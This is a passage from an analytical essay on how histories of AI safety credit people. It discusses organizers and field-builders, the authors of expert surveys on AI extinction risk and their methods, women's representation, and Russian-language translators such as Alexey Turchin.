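More than one contributor can also deserve full credit for the same organization. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS, but he also credits a personal grant, encouragement from his mentor Evan Hubinger, and the donors who paid to start Apollo. AI Safety Camp counts both of Apollo's founders among its alumni. All of this could be true, because Apollo may have needed every one of these contributions.

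The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem for funders, who need to know whether another $1 million would produce more researchers, than for historians, who mostly need to show that someone's work mattered to what happened. There is no comparison group for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* either, so historians who accept readers' testimony about its influence should give similar weight to participants' testimony about organizers.

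Organizers can also matter to the field's history without having done good. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter argued that efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. Bergal answered that anyone who counts the companies among the effects must also count the wider movement that prepared for the risks. If the commenter is right that recruitment led to these companies, organizers belong in the history even more.

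### Organizers in the head counts

80,000 Hours says that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing AI risk in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. The later figure relies on Stephen McAleese's estimate of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

"Non-technical" in this count means policy, governance and advocacy, and there is no category for operations or training. McAleese sorted whole organizations, so the 20 people at MATS and the 18 at Constellation, a shared office and events center in Berkeley, count as technical researchers. BlueDot and AI Safety Camp are missing from both lists. The totals therefore don't show how many organizers the field has.

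The totals are also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's figures. Nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students working full time in the field would be almost everyone in a field of about 1,100, so BlueDot most likely uses a wider definition. McAleese counted staff at organizations known for AI safety, and one academic commenter objected that this leaves out a lot of people, especially at universities.

### Kidd's case for founders

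In 2025 Kidd argued that AI safety gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers and too little to founders and field-builders. He wrote the piece with ChatGPT and credited it.

He thought the field needed people to start organizations and training programs if it was to grow much faster. Applications to MATS were rising 1.8-fold a year from would-be fellows and 2.2-fold from would-be mentors, but the number of working researchers was rising only 1.25-fold. In his view, the people most worried about AI tend to be skeptical, cautious and fond of theory, which makes them poorly suited to founding organizations. They are also drawn to research because it brings more respect, better pay and easier access to the offices where funders and advisors spend their time.

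Kidd traced this to the academics and programmers who shaped the early community and admired original thinking more than raising money or managing people. He also complained that when the 80,000 Hours podcast did interview founders, they nearly always had research-heavy roles.

Kidd uses "founder" to mean someone who builds an organization. Founder-centered histories mostly follow thinkers, so they can leave out founders in Kidd's sense. Wikipedia's editors did this when they reduced Brian and Sabine Atkins to funders. The two 2026 accounts don't even name the Stanford students who started MATS.

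One reply to Kidd is that the field is mainly short of good ideas. If few research plans are worth staffing, new organizations will mostly employ people on bad ones, and researchers with good plans deserve their higher standing. Kidd answered that many promising plans could absorb more people, and that if ideas were scarce, the field should fund more attempts to find them. Another reply is that fast growth lowers quality. Kidd said that later-stage programs and grantmakers could keep their standards high, and that a larger field would be worth having even if the average researcher were somewhat weaker.

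These answers are reasonable but largely untested. Kidd described his post as mostly "hot takes" and declared an obvious conflict of interest, because he runs the kind of program he wants people to admire. A review that Thomas-Walters cites found the field short of senior mentors, experienced operators, field-builders and grantmakers, while research programs were about to graduate more than 2,000 fellows in 2026. These findings support Kidd's plea for builders but weaken the case for training more junior researchers, which is what MATS does.

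Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was more favorable. He told Bergal it was unclear whether his own approach or MATS's had done more for technical safety research. He also said events had discredited the kind of reasoning that would once have discouraged people from working on MATS.

### Whether status has changed

In 2026 several organizations began making roughly the same point as Kidd. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026) called for program managers, operations staff and founders. BlueDot Impact's announcement of an online event, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, reported that research jobs attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attracted only a few. 80,000 Hours now recommends field-building as one of the most important careers in AI safety. Bergal thinks that many people joining research and policy organizations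 would do more good by building new ones.

Applicants have been slower to change. The field-building organizations Kairos and Constellation estimated that about 2,000 people would train as research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 for other kinds of work. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos also trains students to lead university groups, and most of those students have gone on to research.

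All of these organizations recruit or train people, so they have reasons to describe a shortage. The shortage may also have less to do with status than Kidd thinks. 80,000 Hours says that field-building has lower median pay than technical work, leaves people with less visible work to show, and makes it harder to move into research than research makes it to move into field-building. People who had watched AI Safety Camp run on unpaid labor, or AI Safety Support close while it waited for an answer, could admire organizers and still prefer a salaried job. One commenter on Bergal's post suggested insurance that would pay people whose projects fail a monthly stipend until they find other work.

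Higher status would not necessarily leave historians better records, either. In 2026 interviews with staff at AI safety organizations, one person described joining a six-year-old organization that had no written record of how it had made its decisions. The newcomer had to track down former employees one by one to find out.

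## How surveys and forecasts are used without their authors' names

Researchers who survey experts or forecast AI progress publish under their own names, so they should be easy to credit. Yet their results can still reach the public as the opinion of "AI researchers", with no mention of who ran the survey or made the forecast.

### The people who asked

In 2008 and 2009 a group at the Singularity Institute that included Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Michael Anissimov built The Uncertain Future, a website that turned visitors' guesses about technology into a forecast of when human-level AI might arrive. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked a group of experts when it might arrive.

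The philosopher Vincent Müller ran another survey with Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reproduce their invitation to the 100 most cited people in the field. In it, they told recipients that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming *Superintelligence*, so Müller contributed to the most famous book in the usual history of AI safety. At least one later account leaves him out. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that "Bostrom (2014) cites a survey" in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. This is apparently the survey with Müller, but readers wouldn't learn that Bostrom was citing his own research.

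Katja Grace has led the best-known series of surveys, at the Berkeley research group AI Impacts. She ran the first in 2016 with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she answers critics of the surveys, Grace recalls that the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Zhang led a separate survey in 2019, which 524 of 2,652 invited researchers answered. Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers at length for a project called AI Risk Discussions. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a later set of 17 interviews with safety experts, credits that project to Gates by name but Grace's surveys only to AI Impacts.

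The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Ezra Karger and ten colleagues wrote up its 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also checks how forecasts turn out. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who had expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who had expected it later.

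### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team wrote individually to about 20,000 people and paid respondents $50. In the invitation, the team described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Before the survey, the team had asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood the questions.

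Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

Much of this was office work. Somebody had to find thousands of addresses, send reminders and get $50 to about 2,000 people in many countries with different banking systems, a task Grace calls "miserable". Rebecca Ward-Diorio is the first person thanked in both the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the journal version, but neither describes what she did. The preprint also thanks by name the respondents who agreed to be named, but the journal version's acknowledgments leave them out. The preprint only thanks Zach Stein-Perlman and John Salvatier, while the journal version lists both as authors, perhaps because it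 also reports the 2022 survey, which Stein-Perlman helped to run.

The surveys include two questions about human-level AI. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimate when full automation of labor will be feasible, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups should consider what will be possible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

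Respondents also get two kinds of question about extinction. Everyone is asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also gets one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The first is how likely it is that progress in AI will one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is how likely it is that people's inability to control advanced AI systems will cause that outcome. The third is the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years.

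The table shows the main results of the three published waves.

| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

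The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which may be part of the reason. AI Impacts also invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but those who had published at the original two gave very similar answers to the rest.

The median has stayed at 5%, but individual answers vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general extinction question in 2023, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, far above the median. 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

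AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024 but has apparently not published it. In July 2025 the forum user AlexChalk asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Three months later she still described them as coming soon.

Other teams have published more recent surveys of AI researchers. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The article's summary attributes the finding to "a new survey of artificial intelligence researchers" and doesn't mention who conducted it.

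### How wording changes the answers

Some seemingly trivial changes in wording make a large difference to forecasts. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents a set of years and asks how likely a milestone is by each. It gives the other half a set of probabilities and asks how many years it will be until the milestone is that likely. In 2023, respondents given probabilities put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those given years put it 34 years away.

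The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, or nearly. Respondents nevertheless predicted that full automation of labor would come 69 years after machines could do every task, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering about all jobs, respondents had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job they expected to be among the last automated. This may have made full automation seem more distant.

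The extinction answers are inconsistent too. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the general question should get the higher probability. But the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

Karger and colleagues found the largest effect, among college graduates without special expertise. When people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates of the risk from AI fell nearly a millionfold. If AI researchers are similarly suggestible, their 5% could correspond to almost any level of risk. Grace doubts this. She argues that someone who thought the risk was one in a million and felt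 obliged to give a whole percentage would enter 0% or 1%, and that nobody else seems to have observed so large an effect. AI researchers are also more used to working with numbers. Even so, the lightning experiment makes it risky to treat 5% as a measurement of danger.

Zhang's survey, whose median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, is also hard to compare with Grace's. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the original questions.

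A survey report can also change what a figure means. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute presented as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute then corrected the report to match the question.

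Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers told "a very different story" from the idea that computer scientists are fixated on extinction. The two surveys need not conflict, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate. In Grace's survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

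### Who answered and who didn't

When the 2023 results came out, critics complained most loudly about who had taken part and who had written the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

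Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, as she generally does when strangers email her requests for more work. She suspected that junior people who get less email were more likely to reply. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts' funders included organizations tied to effective altruism that had paid for campaigns about existential risk.

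A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the survey's results, argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and that with a response rate of 15% their absence could change the results.

Grace has answered most of these points in detail. The vague invitation gave people little reason to choose whether to take part based on their views on risk. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. Among people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median risk estimate was still 5%.

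She also checked some groups that were less likely to respond. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often and gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate would have made the published figure too low. She says money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce bias to please funders.

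The result for people who had barely thought about AI risk is the strongest of these arguments, since few of them could have joined out of conviction. It isn't conclusive, because even they chose to spend 15 minutes on a survey that 85% of their colleagues skipped. If half the respondents gave a risk of 5% or more, that is about 7.5% of everyone contacted, and nobody knows what most of the others think. The answer about dropouts is also more convincing for 2023 than for 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish.

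How much non-response matters depends on what the survey is used to show. It can estimate the typical AI researcher's opinion only if the people who didn't respond resemble those who did. But Grace also wanted to test the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That is more than 1,500 published researchers, and non-response doesn't change that count.

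More broadly, Dietterich doubts that such guesses reflect the actual risk, since he doesn't think most respondents analyze it carefully. Grace concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and calls for more dedicated analysis. Experts have disagreed just as widely about narrower questions. In a 2025 survey, Murphy and colleagues asked experts how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million reward. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

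### Three citations

Three texts that cite the 2023 survey differ in how they credit its makers. These examples can't show how common each practice is. None is a government document, so they also don't show how officials cite the figures.

Scientific American's article names Grace as the survey's co-lead author and identifies AI Impacts as the organization behind it. There was more reason to include these details than in most news stories, because the article is about the survey itself and quotes her replies to critics. It also describes the headlines from that January, all versions of the claim that "researchers" saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

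*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a halt to the race toward superintelligence, attributes its figure to "a 2023 survey" and "survey respondents at top AI conferences". It reports the result carefully, even keeping the condition that machines would first have to outperform people at everything, but the text cites the survey only by reference number, without naming its authors or organization. The same passage quotes Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk by name.

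*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, falls between the two. It begins its sentence with "a 2023 survey of AI researchers" and then gives the surnames of Grace, Stein-Perlman and Ben Weinstein-Raun in brackets. The sentence doesn't mention AI Impacts, but a reader could quickly find the authors.

Grace's name is better known inside the field. The forum user who wanted newer surveys put her name in the post's title and called the 2022 survey "Grace's earlier survey", though Stein-Perlman and Weinstein-Raun had worked on it too. Her colleagues can thus be overlooked in favor of her, much as Müller was in favor of Bostrom.

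In November 2026, Kauk put the general extinction question, word for word, to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than those of the human respondents. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published expert polls and other human writing. If so, the work of Grace and others now influences what chatbots tell people about AI risk, and users have even less chance of tracing a number to the people who collected it.

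In a smaller example, a stored copy of Wikipedia from May 2024 redirected readers from Katja Grace's name to the article on MIRI, though an editor may have changed this since. The redirect had some basis, because MIRI was one of the affiliations Grace could use when she sent out the 2022 survey, and Wikipedia commonly redirects readers when a person has no article of their own. But the MIRI article is about another organization, and its summary box still listed Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon as key people in late 2026.

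### Do other fields do the same?

In many fields, people cite statistics without naming who produced them. People who quote the unemployment rate can rarely name a statistician who worked on it, and nobody accuses them of erasing anyone. Survey researchers do the same. When Grace and colleagues compare their results with opinion polls, they write about "the YouGov poll" and "the Harvard Harris poll" and leave individual names to the references. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has a heading about what "experts predict". Even the title *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* draws attention to the people who answered.

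This is a good reply to anyone who sees the missing names as a special injustice in AI safety. Without a count across several fields, we can't tell whether AI safety treats its survey researchers worse than economics or public health does. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers in AI safety and ethics tend to value research with human subjects less than others do. That could lower the standing of people who run surveys, but the study didn't examine credit.

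The comparison with polls works less well for the campaign text. "A Gallup poll" leaves out the employees but names the firm, so readers can judge the result by the firm's record. "A 2023 survey" names neither, so readers can't easily learn that AI Impacts wrote the questions or that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work, the facts that critics thought most important. Naming the organization would both credit its staff and expose them to those criticisms.

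Several teams have asked AI researchers about extinction, and a defender of founder-centered history could add that any competent pollster might have done so. Grace and her colleagues went further by putting almost identical questions to similar groups of researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Without that persistence, nobody could have seen the expected date of high-level machine intelligence move by 13 years in little more than a year.

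A campaigner who needs one number from a survey can reasonably name the authors only in a reference. But historians have less excuse for doing this when they explain how fear of extinction spread beyond a few famous thinkers, because the surveys are among the main evidence that it did.

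## Whether histories underrepresent the women who took part

Sabine Atkins, Amy Willey Labenz and Katja Grace have each gone uncredited in at least one history of AI safety, but so have Brian Atkins, Tyler Emerson and many other men. Histories of the field name few women. This may be because few women took part, because historians left out women who did, or both. Nobody can measure the omissions without some idea of how many women took part.

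### How many women took part

Nobody seems to have counted the women among all of AI safety's authors or staff. The best recent figures come from training programs. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* breaks down applicants to the mentoring program by gender. ARENA, a five-week London course in the machine-learning skills used in safety research, reports how many women attend. For people already in the field, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Older figures come from communities that many people in the field came through, such as effective altruism and the LessWrong blog.

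| Date | Group | Women | Group size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | MATS applicants | 430 | 1,373 | 31% |
| Summer 2026 | MATS applicants who met the mentors' standard | 30 | 107 | 28% |
| May–June 2026 | ARENA participants | 7 | 26 | 27% |
| Previous course | ARENA participants | 10 | 29 | 34% |
| 2024 | Effective altruists | 504 | 1,916 | 26% |
| 2024 | Alignment researchers | About 12 | About 125 | About 10% |
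| 2014 | Effective altruists | 194 | 863 | 22% |
| 2011 | LessWrong readers | 92 | 1,090 | 8% |

Women's share of MATS applicants has risen slowly, from 24% three cohorts earlier. But MATS (2026) counted 2,203 applicants that summer, and the table leaves out more than a third of them because they didn't finish the application or didn't give their gender. MATS also rejects most applicants. In the winter of 2023–24, according to MATS, men outnumbered women by four to one among its fellows and by twelve to one among the mentors who taught them.

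The survey of alignment researchers found almost nine men for each woman, but its sample was informal. AE Studio, the technology company that ran it, recruited nearly all respondents through posts on two forums and offered to donate $40 for each one, according to its fuller report, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company surveyed about 250 effective altruists in the same way and found two men for each woman, whereas the movement's own much larger survey that year found 2.6. The reported share of women among alignment researchers could easily be wrong by several percentage points too.

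Historians write mostly about the early years, and the only figure for the share of women in that period comes from the 2011 LessWrong survey. The survey is a rough proxy for the field, since only 180 of its 1,090 respondents chose hostile AI as the catastrophe they feared most. Its organizer also noted that the percentage of women had tripled since 2009, so the share may have been even lower in the field's first years.

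These shares are not unusual for AI research. Women were about a tenth of the people Grace's team invited to its 2023 survey. They are better represented in some related work. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) sampled researchers who study how computers process language and found that women were 30% of those working on fairness, 34% on ethics and 40% on bias.

### Why so few

The simplest explanation is that AI safety recruited from groups that were already mostly male. MATS has estimated that men make up about 80% of software engineers and physicists. CIO Dive, citing LinkedIn, reports that women's share of AI jobs is about 10 percentage points lower than their share of other jobs.

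Selection by the training programs seems to matter less. Across the four most recent MATS cohorts, 7.8% of female applicants and 8.2% of male applicants met the mentors' standard. Women did slightly better than men in two cohorts and slightly worse in the other two, which looks like chance. So at MATS, at least, the gap comes mainly from who applies. These figures can't show whether some women decided not to apply because they expected to be unwelcome or to fail.

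Sandberg writes that Oxford's formal rules made it impossible for FHI to hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral job at an elite university. He says this hurt minorities and in some instances "practically blocked" FHI from hiring people from underrepresented groups. He doesn't mention women specifically or say how often this happened, and he had a long list of complaints about the university by then. FHI's own practices may also have put some people off. It preferred contracts of two or three years and renewed perhaps 30% of them, which is a harder risk to take for someone with children to support.

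*Bridging EA's Gender Gap* collects suggestions from about 60 people, some 40 of them women, at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam. In small groups, they spent 15 minutes listing possible reasons for the shortage of women in effective altruism and another 15 listing remedies. The reasons they listed are useful as hypotheses, but brainstorming can't establish which are true, and people who had stayed away from effective altruism were not there to explain why.

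*Announcing Athena* introduced a program for women in alignment research, with a week in Oxford followed by two months of remote mentoring. The announcement cited studies on the benefits of diversity, which one commenter called "dubious". He would not have objected if the organizers had just said that some women prefer programs of their own. Another commenter thought it was simpler to argue that the field needs everyone it can get, so it shouldn't put off capable people because of their gender.

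Claire Short, who organized Athena, regretted emphasizing the studies. She said the program was based mainly on her interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, which revealed recurring problems. It was also partly meant, she added, to keep women who might otherwise leave. Her interviews address the problem more directly than the studies did, but readers of the announcement couldn't check them.

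In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, the share of women was higher among people who had joined recently than among those who had joined years earlier. The movement may have become better at recruiting women, or many of the women who joined early may have left by 2024. If women did leave sooner than men, a survey of today's veterans would make the early community look more male than it was, and so would a history that relied on their memories.

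### A test for omission

A simple ratio separates low participation from omission:

Representation ratio = (women named ÷ everyone named) ÷ (women who took part ÷ everyone who took part)

If women were 20% of the participants and are 20% of the people in a history, the ratio of the second share to the first is 1. If they are 10% of the people in the history, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests the historian left out women more often than men. An accurate history of a field that shut many women out would also have a ratio of 1, so a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the field treated women fairly.

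Anna Salamon is the only woman on one researcher's list of eleven people who set up AI safety's early institutions and ideas before around 2015. The others are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Carl Shulman, Scott Alexander, Holden Karnofsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Wei Dai, Shane Legg and Geoff Anders. The researcher, who had joined the field between about 2015 and 2020, gave the list in a LessWrong discussion about whether the first people to worry about AI were unusually good thinkers or just lucky, and warned that it relied on intuition and gossip.

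One of the eleven names, or 9%, is a woman's. If women made up 20% of the plausible candidates, their share of the list is 0.45 times their share of the candidates. In a list this short, that gap could be due to chance. Eleven names picked at random from those candidates would include no women 8.6% of the time and exactly one woman 23.6% of the time, so an unbiased list would include one woman or none about 32% of the time.

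The 20% is only an illustration. The next table replaces it with figures from the surveys.

| Women's share of candidates | Source of the figure | Ratio | Chance of one woman or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | LessWrong readers, 2011 | 1.08 | 76% |
| About 10% | AE Studio, 2024 | 0.91 | 70% |
| 20% | Illustration | 0.45 | 32% |
| 22% | Effective altruists, 2014 | 0.40 | 25% |

The LessWrong figure is probably the best match, because most people on the list were active on LessWrong or in the circles around it before 2014. By that figure, women are slightly overrepresented on the list. Even by the highest figure, chance would produce a list with this few women one time in four. That probability would fall below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if women made up more than about 36% of the candidates, and none of the early surveys found a share close to that.

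The same researcher gave 14 examples of people who came later, and only one, Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organization METR, is a woman. Adding these to the earlier 11 names gives a longer, more informative list, with two women among 25 names. If women were 20% of the candidates throughout, an unbiased list would include two or fewer women about 10% of the time. If they were 10%, it would do so about 54% of the time. The later names were only a few examples, though, and the researcher was one of them.

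Most published histories repeat the same few names, so combining ten short ones would give far less information than combining ten independent lists. Someone counting the women could also miss those whose surnames changed, such as Willey Labenz and Sabine Atkins.

### Women whom some accounts leave out

Since ratios from short lists show so little, it helps to look at particular women and compare them with men who did similar work.

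Anna Salamon is the only woman on the founder list. After working on The Uncertain Future and the Visiting Fellows program, she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops introduced many people to the community. A participant in the LessWrong discussion rated the workshops above effective altruism's conferences and introductory university courses, though he thought they fell far short of a serious science of human rationality. People from that time remember her as a founder, but the short histories in research papers usually start with Yudkowsky and Bostrom and don't mention her. They also leave out Vassar, who was the Singularity Institute's president. Both are better known for running organizations than for writing, which explains their absence at least as well as gender does.

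Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Krakovna went on to do safety research at DeepMind, and Chita-Tegmark is a psychologist. The usual story names only Tegmark as a founder, omitting Aguirre as well as the two women and treating Tallinn purely as a donor. Tegmark was already a well-known professor and author, so a writer with room for one name would probably have chosen him whatever the others' gender. To say whether he deserves most of the credit, a historian would need to know who raised the money and who organized the Puerto Rico conference, which the title of founder doesn't show.

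Chita-Tegmark is married to Tegmark, and Sabine Atkins also founded an institute with her husband. A writer may assume that the less famous spouse was just helping. The Atkinses' case only partly supports this, since Wikipedia's editors added Sabine late but eventually demoted both spouses.

The founder list also leaves out Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark, although they helped set up an institution during the period it covers. Adding the missing founders of the Future of Life Institute and the Singularity Institute, three women and four men, would raise the total from one woman in 11 to four in 18, or 22%. This comparison is a little unfair to the list because both institutes had women among their founders, and adding DeepMind's other two founders, both men, would lower the share to 20%. The result depends heavily on whether "founder" means someone who started an organization or someone whose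 ideas caught on.

Sandberg's report includes women in its account of FHI's program on the governance of AI but gives them little credit. Five of the nine people in its photograph from around the program's launch in 2017 are women: Tanya Singh, Baobao Zhang, Jade Leung, Roxanne Heston and Laura Pomarius. The paragraph about the launch names only Allan Dafoe, who came to FHI to establish the program. A reader who skipped the caption, which misspells Zhang's surname, would learn of only one person who built what became FHI's largest team. Still, it is reasonable to name the person in charge, and a group photograph is poor evidence of who did what.

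Governance may also have attracted more women than technical research did. Among 719 MATS applicants who gave their gender, interest in AI governance skewed most toward women, and interest in how neural networks work internally skewed most toward men. If so, a history of technical ideas would draw from a pool with a smaller share of women than a history that included policy.

The same is true of office work and organizing. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 20% of men but only 14% of women said research was their main way of having an impact. Women more often chose building organizations (13%, against 8% of men) or building the community (8.5%, against 5%). Given the number of men and women who took part, women made up about 21% of the people pursuing research and about 39% of those building organizations or the community. Respondents work on many causes besides AI, so the percentages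 may differ within AI safety.

If the pattern holds there, a historian could treat male and female researchers alike and still underrepresent women by writing only about research. By the survey's numbers, such a history would have a ratio of about 0.76. Adding more female researchers would raise the ratio but still leave out the women who ran the offices and conferences, along with the men who did the same jobs.

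## What sources from outside the English-speaking world add

The usual story of AI safety includes people from many countries. Nick Bostrom is Swedish and Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, but both worked in English, so English-speaking historians could find them easily. These historians have more trouble finding people who worked only in Russian, Japanese or Chinese.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* is a long English-language chronology that Issa Rice began and Vipul Naik expanded. Its early entries include the Golem of Chełm, from Jewish folklore, and *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave English the word "robot". Among its entries from 1950 to May 2025, the only work in a language other than English seems to be the Chinese edition of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly research digest that Rohin Shah started in 2018. The 2018 entries also include an article urging effective altruists to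 become China specialists, but nobody who worked on AI safety in China.

The compilers tried to include the launch of each AI safety organization. Their list of missing items includes "Translations of Superintelligence?"

### A translator in Moscow

Alexey Turchin was born in Moscow in 1973, studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and joined the Russian Transhumanist Movement. His biography in IEET's talk announcement *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?* mentions his translations of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Lifeboat Foundation, which works on threats to human survival, credits him on its *Advisory Board* page with all the Russian translations on its site, including that of Yudkowsky's essay on AI as a factor in global risk. Timelines Wiki has an entry for the 2008 book that contains the original essay, but none for Turchin or his translation.

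Turchin also translated Bostrom's paper on how humanity might die out. A Russian copy, titled *УГРОЗЫ СУЩЕСТВОВАНИЮ ЧЕЛОВЕЧЕСТВА* ("Threats to the Existence of Humanity"), has Bostrom's name at the top and Turchin's after the last of the 26 notes, just before the bibliography, so a cataloguer who copied only the heading would credit Bostrom alone.

The notes show some of the work Turchin did as the translator of Bostrom's paper, a role that publishers often credit in small print. For "memetic", he kept the English word in brackets and explained it in Russian. He translated "unmixed blessings are hard to come by" as a sentence that means roughly "pure grace seldom comes to visit", and again left the English beside it so that readers could judge the translation.

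Turchin wrote a book in Russian, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, about the risks of human extinction in this century. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists the book on its publications page under the name of Bostrom, who contributed a short piece to it in 2008. The piece appears there as a "Parenthetical Word", probably an overly literal translation of a Russian phrase for introductory remarks.

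Turchin later wrote in English too. In the first issue of a newsletter on Russia and global risks, Turchin (2019) observed that most work on preventing global catastrophes happened in the West, especially the United States, Britain and Sweden. He warned that good policies there might not help if a catastrophe began somewhere else.

His English biographies and articles make him fairly easy to trace, so he is probably not typical. A translator who never wrote in English would leave English-speaking historians much less to find. It is also hard to tell how many people such translations reached. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's appeal to Russians, one commenter recalled hearing 12-year-olds on a beach talk about his Harry Potter story, although their parents had no connection to his community. If the children had read it in Russian, somebody had translated it, but the commenter didn't say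 who.

### Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

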